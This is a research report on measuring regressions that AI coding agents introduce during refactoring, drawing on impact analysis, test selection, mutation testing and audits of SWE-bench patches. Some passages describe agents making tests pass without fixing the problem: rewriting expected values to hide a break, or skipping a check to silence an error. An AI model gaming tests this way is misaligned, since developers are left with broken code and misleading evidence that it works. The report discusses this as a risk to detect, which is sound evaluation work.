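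People also disagree about what an edit affects. Three of the researchers independently labelled the affected items in the same 100 commits. On average, the items that two researchers both chose made up 51% of the items that either chose, which corresponds to an F1 of roughly 68%. They also had the easier job of sorting code that had already changed. A tool with an F1 of 33% has a lot of room to improve, but 100% is not a realistic target.

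### 1,455 refactorings and a rule that flagged almost all of them

*When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) is the largest attempt to apply impact analysis to refactorings written by language models. The study used 150 files from 15 open-source Java projects. Each file had at least one code-quality warning and some visible connection to the rest of its project. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each rewrote every file twice, once from a single prompt and once in separate planning, rewriting and checking steps. Of the 1,500 attempts, 1,455 produced a complete file.

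The models received the whole file and a summary of its surroundings, including the methods that other files use and the names of those files. The prompt also included an instruction to preserve public methods and everything else visible from outside. The experiment therefore does not test the partial context an agent would have.

Waseem and colleagues compared each rewritten file with the original in several ways:

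| Check | Candidates covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rules about interfaces and dependencies | 1,455 | 1,365 rated high risk (93.8%) |
| Callers that use a method missing from the new file | 1,455 | 106 with at least one broken caller (7.3%) |
| Changed conditions, error handling or important calls | 1,455 | 290 with a warning (19.9%) |
| Targeted tests with a clear result | 65 | 60 passed, 5 failed |
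| Compilation | 0 | Not run |

The gap between 93.8% and 7.3% comes mostly from what the rules count. A candidate is high risk if it changes a public method's signature, a constructor or an annotation, among other things, or if its dependency score reaches five. This score is the sum of imports added and removed, types newly used or dropped, and the change in the number of project files it relies on. A rewrite that starts using two more classes from the project can add two to each of these counts, for a score of six. But hidden breakage occurs in code that depends on the edited file, and adding dependencies to the edited file seldom harms that code. The dependency score was the only reason for the high rating in 150 of the 810 high-risk candidates whose reasons the researchers could recover. Raising the threshold to 20 still left 82.6% of the candidates with recorded reasons rated high.

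The published totals suggest that another rule fired almost regardless of what the edit changed. It is supposed to fire when a candidate changes or removes a method that other files use. Of the 150 files, 103 had such a method, so the multi-step setup made 515 attempts on them across five models. The rule fired on 514 of that setup's candidates, but the same tool found a changed public or protected signature in only 204 of the setup's candidates and a removed public method in 76. The most likely explanation is that the tool, which finds methods by matching text patterns instead of parsing the Java code, failed to match the old and new versions of these methods properly.

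The ratings show the same pattern. For 108 files, all five models produced a complete candidate from the single prompt. The five candidates for each file always got the same rating, which was high for 99 files and lower for nine. If the rating measured what a model had done to the file, it would have differed between models for at least some files. The 93.8% therefore mainly reflects the chosen files and the rules.

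Waseem and colleagues warn that the figure is not a failure rate and that nobody has measured the precision of the rules. Of the 60 candidates that passed the targeted tests, 50 had a high-risk rating, which is good evidence of over-flagging. Those 50 could still be unsafe, because the tests may never reach the callers that the rules were meant to protect.

Missing tests are the bigger limitation. The researchers found targeted tests for only 395 candidates, all from the multi-step setup, and 330 of these gave no clear result. That left 65 candidates with a clear result, or 4.5% of the total. Their failure rate was 7.7%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 17%. This interval doesn't account for the possibility that projects with tests that run easily may be unusual.

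The 7.3% is more direct evidence, but of a different kind of failure. The check looks for callers of methods that are missing from the new file. In Java, a call to a missing method normally stops the program from compiling, so the compiler would reveal most of these breaks. The check would find no broken callers for the shop, because parse_price still exists and only the meaning of its result has changed. It never catches a method that returns the wrong unit, or returns zero where it used to raise an error.

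The figure may also be too high for an agent working on a whole repository. Each model returned one replacement file and could not edit the callers. If it renamed a method for good reason, the callers counted as broken, even though an agent could have updated them in the same job. On the other hand, 47 of the files had no detected callers to break. If candidates were spread evenly across the files, the rate among the other 103 was about 11%. Of the 106 candidates, 28 broke one caller each, and 17 broke more than 20.

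Files with more methods used elsewhere tended to have a larger share of candidates with broken callers (a rank correlation of 0.40). This fits the earlier calculation that risk grows with the number of dependent sites. Part of the correlation is automatic, though, because a file without callers has none to break.

### Using an impact set in an evaluation

An impact set is most useful for deciding where to look. In the shop example, an evaluator who opened the 25 flagged sites would find ten that rely on parse_price. Nine of these have tests that check an amount. For the tenth, the subclass call, the evaluator could write a test that compares the reorder budget with its known value. That test would pass on the original program and fail on the agent's version, proving a breakage that the graph shows only as possible. A shorter form of the same information, such as a map of the tests that an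 edit affects, may also help an agent while it works.

The evaluator should prepare the impact set without looking at the agent's edit beyond its starting point, and use the same set for every agent. Otherwise an agent that changes more code gets more checks, and its breakages are easier to find. High recall matters more than high precision because people or a stronger model can discard false alarms once, before any agent runs. Combining methods therefore makes sense. In 21% of commits in RIPPLE's test set, commit history revealed affected code that dependencies missed, even though it scored poorly overall.

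Finding the invoice export and the accounting program takes a different search. An evaluator can look for the function's name in configuration files and other text, list every file and message the edited program produces, and ask who reads them. Testing a random sample of unflagged code is a weaker safeguard, because two missed sites in a repository with thousands of functions would almost certainly fall outside a sample of fifty.

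## What do regression tests catch, and what gets past them?

A regression test can confirm a suspected break, but only if someone runs it and it checks a value that the break changes. A full suite can take hours, so developers and agents often run only part of it. Even the full suite leaves some behaviour unchecked.

### What safe test selection promises

Regression test selection means choosing which tests to rerun after an edit. In 2001, Graves, Harrold and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Regression Test Selection Techniques*, compared several ways of doing this. A technique is safe if, under stated conditions, it selects every test in the suite that can reveal a fault in the new version. The safe technique they tested is an algorithm that Gregg Rothermel and Mary Jean Harrold published in 1997. It uses control-flow graphs, in which each node is a statement and each arrow leads to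 a statement that can run next:

1. While the tests run on the old version, a tool records which arrows each test follows.
2. After the edit, the algorithm walks through the old and new graphs of each function in step.
3. Where the next statements differ, it marks the arrow leading to them as dangerous and stops following that path.
4. It selects every test whose recorded run followed a dangerous arrow.

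A test that followed no dangerous arrow ran only unchanged statements, so it should give the same result as before. This assumes that the tests gave correct results on the old version and still describe the intended behaviour, and that the program runs the same way every time.

Dropping regression tests is risky without a guarantee that the remaining tests will find every fault the full suite would. Graves and colleagues studied nine C programs with known faults, and the median share of tests that exposed a fault was below 7%. The technique that kept as few tests as possible, usually just one, missed the most faults. Safe selection missed none that the full suite would have found, and it still cut the suites to a median of about 20% of their original size on one of the two largest programs and 5% on the other.

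*Regression Test Selection* (Gligoric, 2015) describes Ekstazi, a much simpler tool for Java. For each group of tests, Ekstazi records every file the tests open, including compiled code and configuration files, and stores a checksum (a short number computed from the file's contents). After an edit, it computes the checksums again and reruns any group with a changed file. This selects more tests than comparing individual functions would, because an edit to one method reruns every test group that uses any part of its class.

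This coarseness does let Ekstazi catch changes in method lookup, though, such as those caused by adding a parse_price method to the shop's supplier subclass. No earlier test ran the new method, so a tool that only looks up which tests ran which methods would select no tests. Ekstazi detects that the subclass's file has changed and reruns the tests that used it. On 615 versions of 32 projects, Ekstazi reduced testing time by 32% on average, although on one project with a short suite it took 38% longer than running every test. Ekstazi doesn't track network access or code that runs outside Java, so it can miss tests that depend on these.

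When developers choose by hand which regression tests to run, they often leave out tests affected by their change. Gligoric compared developers' choices with an automated tool's and found that this happened 74% of the time. Agents that run only the tests near their edit probably make similar mistakes.

Safe selection guarantees only that the chosen tests will reveal any fault the whole suite would reveal. In the shop example, all tests pass after the agent's edit, so even selecting no tests would be safe in this sense.

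### Four conditions for exposing a fault

For a test to expose a fault, four things have to happen:

1. **Reach:** the test runs the faulty code.
2. **Infect:** the program's state goes wrong, for example because a variable holds the wrong number.
3. **Propagate:** the error reaches an output or other value that the test can see.
4. **Reveal:** an assertion, the line in a test that compares a result with the expected one, checks that value.

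The first three come from an older model of how faults cause failures, and Li and Offutt later added the fourth, as *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) recounts. The chance that a given test catches a given fault is therefore a product:

P(catch) = P(reach) × P(infect | reach) × P(propagate | infect) × P(reveal | propagate)

Suppose the shop's agent had forgotten to update the checkout. A test with a free item would reach the fault but pass without infecting anything, because zero is the same number in cents and in currency units. A test with one item at 40.00 would infect the total, making it 40 instead of 4000. But this test would also pass if it checked only the delivery charge, which the shop waives above 5000, because both totals are below that limit.

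The three sites that the agent did break fail at different points:

| Broken site | First condition not met | What would expose the break |
|---|---|---|
| Call through a subclass | Reveal: a test runs the import but checks no amount | An assertion on the reorder budget in the existing test |
| Invoice export | Reach: no test runs it | A new test that exports an invoice and checks the price on it |
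| Separate accounting program | Reach: its code is in another repository | A test in the shop that reads the JSON file and expects 4000 |

A coverage report, which lists the lines the tests run, would flag the invoice export as untested. It would show the subclass call as tested, and it would not list the accounting program. The shop can protect the accounting program without running it, because the wrong price is already in a file the shop writes.

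Regression tests often miss faults because no assertion checks the affected state. In *Ripples of a Mutation*, Du, Palepu and Jones (2024) planted more than 40,000 small faults in ten open-source projects and followed their effects through 1.1 million test runs. Once a test had run the faulty code, the state went wrong in 64 to 94% of cases, and the error lasted to the end of the test in 85 to 93% of those. Multiplying the two lowest rates and the two highest gives a range of 55 to 87% for cases where an error lasted to the end of the test. Many of these tests still passed. Of the faults that no test caught, 18.5 to 89.4% had left a wrong state that a further check might have detected.

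These rates probably overstate how well tests catch faults introduced by refactoring. Many of the planted faults caused an unexpected exception that ended the test early, but a fault such as a price in the wrong unit causes no exception. Mutation testing can measure how many faults of a particular kind a suite misses.

### TDAD: giving the agent a map of affected tests

If an agent breaks something that an existing test checks, running that test should reveal it. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) presents a tool to help agents pick the right tests. The tool builds a graph of a Python repository's files, functions, classes and tests, and links tests to code through matching names, calls and imports. It then writes a text file listing the related tests for each source file. The agent gets this file with 20 lines of instructions to fix the bug, search the file for related tests, run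 them and fix any failures.

Alonso and colleagues ran a small model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, on the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in three setups. One used a default prompt, another added instructions to write tests first and then the code, and the third added the map. Afterwards they ran the benchmark's pass-to-pass tests on every patch that was not empty:

| | Default prompt | Tests first | With the map |
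|---|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Empty patches | 14 | 25 | 26 |
| Pass-to-pass tests run | 9,245 | 8,040 | 8,536 |
| Of these, failed | 562 | 799 | 155 |
| Test-level regression rate | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Patches with a regression | 26 of 86 | 25 of 75 | 25 of 74 |
| Patch-level regression rate | 30% | 33% | 34% |

The test-level rate, the share of tests that failed, fell by 70% with the map and rose by more than half with the instructions to write tests first. The patch-level rate, the share of non-empty patches that broke at least one test, did not fall.

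The two rates differ because a few patches broke hundreds of tests each. Two tasks from astropy, an astronomy library, account for 390 of the 407 failures that the map seems to have prevented. Failures fell from 322 to 12 in one task and from 80 to none in the other, but the second drop happened only because the agent with the map submitted an empty patch. The higher rate in the tests-first setup likewise comes from three Django tasks in which the agent's patch failed every pass-to-pass test.

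Alonso and colleagues list five tasks with especially severe regressions, including all of these. Without those five tasks, the test-level rates are 1.8% for the default prompt, 1.6% for tests first and 1.7% with the map. Dropping the worst cases after seeing the results leaves out any benefit the map has in avoiding severe regressions. But each setup ran only once per task, and five tasks are too few to show that the map prevents such regressions or that the other instructions cause them.

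The empty patches make the map's patch-level regression rate look worse. Patches with a regression barely changed in number, from 26 to 25, while non-empty patches fell from 86 to 74. Alonso and colleagues suggest that the agent held back when the map showed a high risk, but the tests-first setup produced almost as many empty patches without a map. A simpler explanation is that both setups gave the model more to do within the same limits of 15 minutes per task and a 32,000-token context window.

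The size of the model matters too. Alonso and colleagues ran a version compressed to fit on consumer hardware, and they think the long tests-first instructions took up space the model needed for code. They warn that a leading model may not have this problem. They also tried the map with another small model on 25 tasks but found no regressions with or without it, so this experiment could not show an effect on regressions.

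None of the patches with a regression resolved its issue, so anyone who checked whether the bug was gone would have rejected them. Most of the failing tests were already in the repository, where the agent could have run them. The experiment is therefore about breakage that ordinary testing reveals. In the shop example, both the map and Chianti would point the agent only to tests that pass.

The patch-level rate is the better starting point for measuring hidden breakage because it estimates how often a developer receives a damaging patch. The test-level rate depends heavily on how many tests run the broken code. If 30 of the shop's tests went through the checkout, forgetting the checkout could count as 30 failures, while the wrong reorder budget counts as none. It would be safer to report both rates and to divide the number of damaging patches by all tasks attempted, so that an agent cannot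 change its rate just by submitting fewer patches. Calculated this way, the patch-level rates for the three setups are 26%, 25% and 25%.

### SWE-CI: regressions over many rounds of work

An agent that maintains a program for months has many more chances to break it. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of work, scores new features and preserved behaviour separately, because an agent that adds features but breaks old ones can get the same simple pass rate as an agent that does neither.

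In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) track regressions across 100 tasks from 68 Python repositories. Each task starts from an old version of the code, and the target is the developers' own later version, on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead. Two agents work toward it for up to 20 rounds. In each round, an "architect" agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, a "programmer" agent edits the code, and an outside system runs the tests. The programmer may read the tests but not run or edit them.

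Chen and colleagues tested 20 models and measured their zero-regression rate, the share of tasks in which a model did not break a passing test at any point. Most scored below 0.25, and only two Claude Opus models scored above 0.5.

This is a strict measure, because small risks add up over rounds as they do over dependent sites. If each round has an independent chance r of a regression, the zero-regression rate after N rounds is (1 − r)ᴺ. Over 20 rounds, an r of about 7% lowers the rate to 0.25, and an r of about 3% lowers it to 0.5. Stronger models also tend to finish in fewer rounds, which gives them fewer chances to cause a regression. If a model typically finished in five rounds, a rate of 0.5 would mean an r of about 13%, which is worse per round than the 20-round model with a rate of 0.25. The ranking therefore reflects both how carefully a model edits and how quickly it finishes.

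Chen and colleagues also report that most models caused regressions more often in later rounds, but only 12 of 20 did, which is weak evidence of a general trend. Newer models always scored higher overall than older ones from the same company, so the models released since March 2026 may well have better zero-regression rates too.

Agents in SWE-CI are not allowed to run tests, so it measures how often they break things when they get no feedback while they work. An agent that could run the suite would probably notice and repair many of these regressions. It could not notice breakage outside the suite, which SWE-CI does not count either. The tasks also call for new behaviour, so the rate for a refactoring agent could be quite different.

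### When the agent rewrites the tests

An agent often has to edit tests when it refactors real code. If the shop had a test that expected parse_price to return 4000, the agent would be right to change the expected value to 40.00. Now suppose a different test expected a reorder budget of 400,000 cents, and the agent's mistake reduced the result to 4,000. The agent could also make this test pass by dividing the expected value by 100, but that would remove the evidence of the break. The two edits look almost identical, so to tell them apart, a reviewer has to know that the developer asked for a new return value from parse_price and did not ask for a new reorder budget.

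*Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (Haroon, Khan and Gulzar, 2026) studied what happens when models write new tests after a program changes. Eight models wrote tests for small Java and Python programs, and the researchers kept only programs for which every test passed. They then made a small edit to each program and had the model write a new suite in a fresh session. After edits that left behaviour unchanged, such as renaming a variable or adding an empty "else" branch, only 79% of the new tests passed. The share of branches (the alternative paths at each decision) that the tests ran fell from 76% to 69%, and many of the original tests had no counterpart in the new suite.

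Part of this fall probably comes from how the programs were chosen, since a second attempt at the unedited programs might also have failed some tests. But the result is still a good reason not to treat a regenerated suite as a replacement for the old one, even when the program's behaviour is the same.

When an edit did change behaviour, 66% of the new tests passed, and more than 99% of the tests that failed would have passed on the original program. Haroon and colleagues see this as a weakness, because the models based the tests on the usual version of the program instead of the code they were given. But this could help detect hidden breakage, since the failing tests would have exposed the edit if it had been a mistake. An agent that has to make all tests pass might then hide the breakage by replacing the expected values with whatever the new code returns.

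An evaluator can avoid the problem by keeping a copy of the original tests where the agent cannot change it. Before any agent runs, the evaluator decides which tests the requested change makes obsolete and updates or removes them, as safe selection also requires. The remaining tests should pass unchanged on the refactored program.

### Tests that still pass but no longer check the behaviour

Some tests need attention even though they pass. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, present TEBench, a benchmark of 314 tasks from ten Java projects. The agent receives a project in which developers have already changed the program but not the tests. It has to find the tests that need updating and add any that are missing. Shang and colleagues compare its choices with the developers' own test changes:

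| Type of test | What happens after the code change | Average F1 for finding it |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking | The test no longer compiles or passes | 60% |
| Missing | Developers add a test for behaviour that the change introduces or exposes | 53% |
| Stale | The test passes, but developers update it anyway | 36% |

One task comes from a change to how jsoup, a library for reading HTML, splits its output into lines. A test called unwrap removes the line breaks before comparing the output with the expected text, so it passes whether or not they are right. In terms of the four conditions, the error reaches the test, but the test removes it before the assertion. Similarly, a test in the shop that stripped punctuation from a printed price would accept "40.00" in place of "4000".

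Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode all repaired the failing jsoup tests, and none of them changed `unwrap`. Codex found two of the failing tests only when it ran the full suite, because they were in a different part of the project. It stopped once everything passed and coverage was adequate. Its instructions said that passing tests were not enough and suggested checking coverage. Checking coverage could not help here, because a coverage report would count the code as tested whether or not the test detected the new line breaks.

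All seven combinations of agent and model scored similarly overall, with an F1 of 46 to 49%. Shang and colleagues describe the agents' method as a loop of running tests, seeing failures and fixing them, which gives the agents no reason to look at a test that passes. For comparison, the researchers tried a simple search for tests that import a changed class and call something that changed in it. This search found 59% of the stale tests, against 42% for the agents, but only 2% of the tests it flagged needed changes. It also missed about a third of the affected tests overall, which suggests that any map built from direct links alone will have large gaps.

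These scores depend on treating the developers' edits as the right answer. *TestEvo-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark of Java tests and code that change together, relies on the same assumption. Developers may leave a stale test alone or improve one that was good enough, so a perfect score is unrealistic. The agents also made extra edits, changing 3.6 tests on average in tasks where the developers changed only one. During a refactoring, each unnecessary change to a test could weaken a check that still worked.

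TEBench covers deliberate changes in behaviour, but a refactoring can also leave stale tests. Suppose the shop's agent writes a new function for decimal prices, switches the shop's code to it and leaves the old parse_price in place. The tests that call parse_price directly still pass, but they check a function that the shop no longer uses. After the edit, an evaluator can look for such tests by listing the functions that only tests call.

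## How can mutation testing measure what a test suite misses?

A passing test suite is reassuring only if its tests would have failed on a broken program. Mutation testing checks this by introducing faults into a working program, one at a time, and counting how many make a test fail.

### Mutants and the mutation score

A mutant is a faulty copy of the program. Tools usually make mutants with mutation operators, which are fixed rules for small edits, such as replacing < with >, changing a constant or deleting a statement. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. A mutant that no test kills survives.

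*Lecture 2*, a set of course notes, gives the example of a function min(a, b) that returns a if a < b and otherwise returns b. Its only test calls min(1, 2) and expects 1.

| Edit | Result of min(1, 2) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Replace < with > | 2 | Killed |
| Always return b | 2 | Killed |
| Replace < with <= | 1 | Survives |

No test could kill the mutant with <=. It takes a different path only when a equals b, and then both paths return the same number. A mutant that behaves exactly like the original is called equivalent, and it should not count against the suite:

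Mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

The score here is 2/2, or 100%, but a tool that missed the equivalent mutant would report 67%. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) note in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* that identifying equivalent mutants is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case, so people have to judge the doubtful ones. Refactoring has the same problem, because a perfect refactoring is an equivalent mutant of the old program.

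A mutation score measures more than coverage does, because killing a mutant requires all four conditions for exposing a fault, not just reaching the code. For example, a mutant in the shop's calculation of the reorder budget would survive.

### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

Many real faults are larger than the tiny errors that most mutants introduce. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) argued in *Hints on Test Data Selection* that mutants can still be useful because tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too, which they called the coupling effect. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues also rely on the assumption that a competent programmer who understands the task will write a program that is close to correct even when it is wrong.

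That assumption is less likely to hold for an agent with partial context, since it may not know what the unread code requires. Its edit can still be literally close to a correct one. For example, the shop's agent got nine of twelve dependent sites right.

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known test of the coupling effect. The researchers collected 357 real faults from five Java programs. For each fault, they compared test suites with and without the one test that exposes it. They counted the fault as coupled to a mutant if adding that test killed at least one more mutant, and 262 faults (73%) met this criterion. Coupling another 32 would have required stronger or new mutation operators, such as one that swaps two arguments of the same type. The researchers saw no suitable operator for the other 63, which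 were mostly wrong algorithms.

The link was weaker when the added test ran no new code. The mutation score rose in 59% of those cases, compared with 94% when the test ran new code. A test that closes the gap around the shop's subclass call would also run no new code, so adding it may not raise the mutation score.

Four of the 63 faults look very much like an unfinished refactoring. A developer might move access to a field that may be empty into a helper method with a safety check, but forget to switch one place over to the helper. Just and colleagues found this in JFreeChart, a Java chart library. Other tests already killed every mutant in the helper, so a test that exposed the forgotten place killed no additional mutants. Four faults out of 357 are weak evidence of how common this is after a refactoring, because the sample came from bug fixes in general.

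Just and colleagues also found that suites with higher mutation scores tended to detect more real faults, even when they compared the suites only on code that both ran. Papadakis and colleagues objected that the study had not controlled for suite size, since a larger suite kills more mutants and finds more faults. When they compared suites of the same size on real faults from four C and five Java programs, the correlation between mutation score and fault detection became weak, or moderate at best. Only about 1% of mutants behaved much like the real faults.

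Even so, the suites with the highest mutation scores found significantly more faults than random suites of the same size. Killing more mutants is therefore a good way to improve a suite, but a mutation score of 75% does not mean the suite catches 75% of real faults. To estimate the share it catches, an evaluator has to plant faults that resemble the real ones of interest.

Planting faults by hand may make a test suite look worse than it is. Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants made with operators resemble real faults, while hand-planted faults seem harder to detect. Just and colleagues point out that only one of the programs in that study, with about 5,900 lines, contained real faults, so the evidence is thin.

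### Wrong variants of correct patches

Language models can write mutants that look more like a plausible mistake. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, used this to look for gaps in the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Their tool, PROBE, works in four steps:

1. It makes variants of the gold patch, changing only the functions that the patch touched. Some variants come from 32 fixed operators. GPT-5-mini writes the others after seeing the issue, the patch and the tests, with instructions to produce something slightly wrong that is still likely to pass. Filters remove duplicates and variants that appear equivalent.
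2. It runs the benchmark's tests on each variant and keeps those that pass.
3. For the surviving variants, the model writes new tests that should pass on the gold patch and fail on the variant.
4. It rewrites the gold patch without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables, and drops any new test that fails on a rewrite. The model also screens out tests that seem tied to the details of the gold patch.

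In 385 of the 500 tasks (77%), at least one wrong variant passed every test. The fixed operators produced such a variant in 50 tasks (10%), and the model wrote one in 380 (76%). For both kinds of variant, the undetected errors were most often in conditions, which accounted for just over half of them.

The 77% shows how often a model that can see the tests and is trying to get past them finds a gap, so I would not read it as a failure rate for agents. Some of the survivors may also be equivalent to the gold patch despite the filters. PROBE produced new tests that demonstrate a gap in 211 tasks (42%), and each of these tests passes on the gold patch and fails on a variant. Many of the remaining tasks may have real gaps for which the model failed to write a good test.

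The new tests lowered the scores of the ten leading agents whose patches were public by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points. PROBE rejected 329 patches that the benchmark had accepted. The researchers examined 66 of these rejections and judged nearly all justified and one ambiguous.

One rejected patch shows the kind of breakage that matters most to this report, in which a change to one function breaks another. In Django, escape() replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML with codes. Another function, urlize(), turns web addresses in text into links, and has to convert those codes back first. The task was to change the format of the codes. The developers updated both functions, but an agent called Trae updated only escape(), so urlize() still converted only the old format. The benchmark's tests checked only the output of escape(), so Trae's patch passed. PROBE found the gap by altering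 urlize() and seeing that no test failed. It then wrote a test that passes text through both functions and checks the final link, and Trae's patch failed it.

We cannot tell from the patch alone whether Trae read urlize() and overlooked the problem or never opened it. Either way, the shop's agent made the same kind of mistake.

Of the 66 rejections the researchers examined, 27 (41%) came from tests that follow behaviour through dependent code in this way. If the sample is typical, about 135 of the 329 rejected patches failed for this reason, or 3.5% of the roughly 3,850 patches the benchmark had accepted from these agents. The true rate is probably higher, because PROBE alters only functions that the developers changed. It could find the gap at urlize() because the gold patch edits that function, but it would not plant a fault in a caller the developers did not change.

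### How many accepted patches are wrong?

Other teams have estimated this for the same benchmark, and their figures range from under 8% to almost 30%, partly because they counted different things.

In *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 first wrote tests for untested code related to each gold patch. It then wrote wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to reject them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted patches from 30 leading agents (19.8%), one of the higher figures reported. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

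Tests written this way can require details of the gold patch that a correct solution doesn't need. SWE-ABS includes steps to prevent this, but the researchers still found the problem in 53 tasks when they inspected the tests by hand. They corrected those tests and kept the tasks in the total. Without those tasks, the count is 1,683 rejections, or 15.2%. I think this is the safer figure, though it also leaves out any real mistakes in those tasks.

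Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. One Django task was to refactor the code that passes a database password to another program. The gold patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches did not, and they failed a new test that uses a numeric password. They are wrong only if numeric passwords have to work. For a pure refactoring, a natural way to decide is to check whether numeric passwords worked in the old program.

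*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a more cautious method. GPT-4o wrote extra tests, and two researchers reviewed every case in which an agent's patch and the gold patch gave different results. *UTBoost* found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests, and 92 of the 584 accepted patches for those tasks were wrong. Fixing the benchmark's test-log parser, which had misread some test names, brought the total to 169 wrong patches. The method finds a gap in the tests only if some agent has already submitted a wrong patch that they accept, so its results depend on which agents took part.

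Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied 877 accepted patches from three agents. When they ran all the developers' existing tests, including those in files the benchmark leaves out, 68 patches (7.8%) failed. They then used PatchDiff, a tool in which a model writes tests that give different results on the agent's patch and the gold patch. It found a difference for 260 patches, an average of 29.6% across the three agents.

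The 29.6% counts patches that behave differently from the gold patch, not all of which are wrong. Li, Xu and colleagues cite it as the share of incorrect patches, but Wang and colleagues did not claim this. They examined 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong, four correct and 51 uncertain. They were usually uncertain because the issue did not specify the behaviour. Scaling this up and adding the patches that only the existing tests had caught, they estimate that 11.0% of accepted patches are wrong. If every uncertain patch were also wrong, the figure would be about 31%.

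Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported issue but broke something else. In SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, creating a point in a certain mode raised a false error about imaginary coordinates. An agent removed the error by skipping the check in that mode, so the library accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

| Study | Accepted patches examined | What it counted | Result |
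|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877 from three agents | Failed an existing developer test | 68 (7.8%) |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 from three agents | Behaved differently from the gold patch | 260 (29.6%) |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 from three agents | Wrong, estimated from a sample of 77 | About 11% |
| UTBoost | 584 for 26 tasks with weak tests | Wrong after human review | 92 (16%) |
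| PROBE | About 3,850 from ten agents | Failed a new test | 329 (8.5%) |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 from 30 agents | Failed a new or corrected test | 2,184 (19.8%) |

The UTBoost percentage is close to the others but covers only tasks already known to have weak tests. When Yu, Cao and colleagues ran UTBoost's tests on their 11,041 patches, the tests rejected only 105.

The gap between PROBE and SWE-ABS is harder to explain, since both cover all 500 tasks. The five agents that appear in both studies had the same original scores in each, but fell by an average of 7.0 points under PROBE's tests and 14.4 under SWE-ABS's, so most of the gap must come from the tests. SWE-ABS used a stronger model and also wrote tests for uncovered code before making any mutants. It is unclear how much of the extra drop comes from real mistakes and how much from overly strict tests.

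Each of these methods misses some errors. Li, Xu and colleagues also ran UTBoost on the patches from their ten agents. It rejected 129, only 14 of which were among the 329 that PROBE rejected. The two tools probably tend to detect different errors, and some rejections are probably mistaken. If the tools had drawn independently from the same pool of wrong patches, so small an overlap would imply about 3,000 wrong patches out of 3,850, which is not credible. All the patches in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates for current agents may differ.

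### Mutants that leave one site behind

These studies show that the tests miss real mistakes, but they concentrate on code in or near the gold patch. SWE-ABS looks for related code only within the same function or class. To measure how well tests guard against partial context, an evaluator needs faults that resemble what an agent does when it updates everything except a site it never saw. One way to build them is:

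1. Start from a complete refactoring, in which every dependent site works correctly.
2. Make one copy of the program for each dependent site, and return only that site to the old convention.
3. Run the tests on every copy.
4. If a copy passes, look for an input on which it behaves differently from the complete refactoring. If there is none, drop the copy as equivalent.

The detection rate d is the share of these one-site mutants that the tests catch.

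The shop has twelve such mutants. The one for the accounting program leaves out the conversion back to cents where the shop writes its JSON file.

| Site left in the old convention | Mutants | Caught | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calls | 9 | 9 | Tests check an amount |
| Call through a subclass | 1 | 0 | A test runs it but checks no amount |
| Invoice export | 1 | 0 | No test runs it |
| Separate accounting program | 1 | 0 | No test checks the price in the JSON file |
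| Total | 12 | 9 | d = 75% |

Ordinary mutants would make the test suite look much more thorough. If an operator made parse_price return zero, the cart test would fail and the mutant would count as killed. The tests for the nine well-covered calls could kill every mutant inside parse_price this way, giving a mutation score of 100% even though the other three call sites had no protection. The same thing happened with the helper method in JFreeChart.

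Step 4 matters because some sites work under both conventions. Code that only checks whether an item is free gives the same result in cents and in currency units, so leaving it unchanged does no harm.

Developers' own refactorings are a good source of complete versions, provided someone checks that they are complete. The commits behind SWE-Bench ProMax, for example, usually span several files, so an evaluator could create mutants by undoing the change at one site at a time. In a language such as Java, some of these mutants will not compile, and they belong in a separate count because the compiler would reveal the break before any test ran.

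The evaluator cannot undo an edit at a site that never needed one, as in the earlier case where a tidied-up parse_price wrongly returns zero for an empty price. The evaluator can instead give the faulty version to each caller in turn, while all the others get the correct version.

### From caught breaks to hidden ones

Once d is known, we can estimate how many breaks the tests miss from how many they catch. The estimate below is simple arithmetic with invented numbers and does not come from any of the studies above. It still needs checking against agents whose breaks are known.

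Assume that each broken refactoring contains exactly one break, that the tests catch a break with probability d, and that the agent has not used these tests to repair its work. If B refactorings are broken, then on average:

- caught = d × B
- hidden = (1 − d) × B

Dividing the second line by the first removes B, which nobody can observe:

hidden = caught × (1 − d) / d

Suppose an agent carries out 200 refactorings and the tests catch a break in 30. With d at 75%, the estimate is 30 × 0.25 / 0.75 = 10 hidden breaks. That brings the estimated total to 40 broken refactorings, with about 6% of the 170 that passed being broken.

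The answer depends heavily on d:

| Detection rate d | Caught | Estimated hidden | Estimated total broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 3 | 33 |
| 75% | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 50% | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 25% | 30 | 90 | 120 |

Twelve mutants are far too few to estimate d precisely. If they were a random sample from a larger set of sites, a 95% interval for d would run from roughly 47% to 91%, and the estimate of hidden breaks would be about 34 at the low end of that interval and 3 at the high end. A reliable measurement would need hundreds of mutants from many refactorings.

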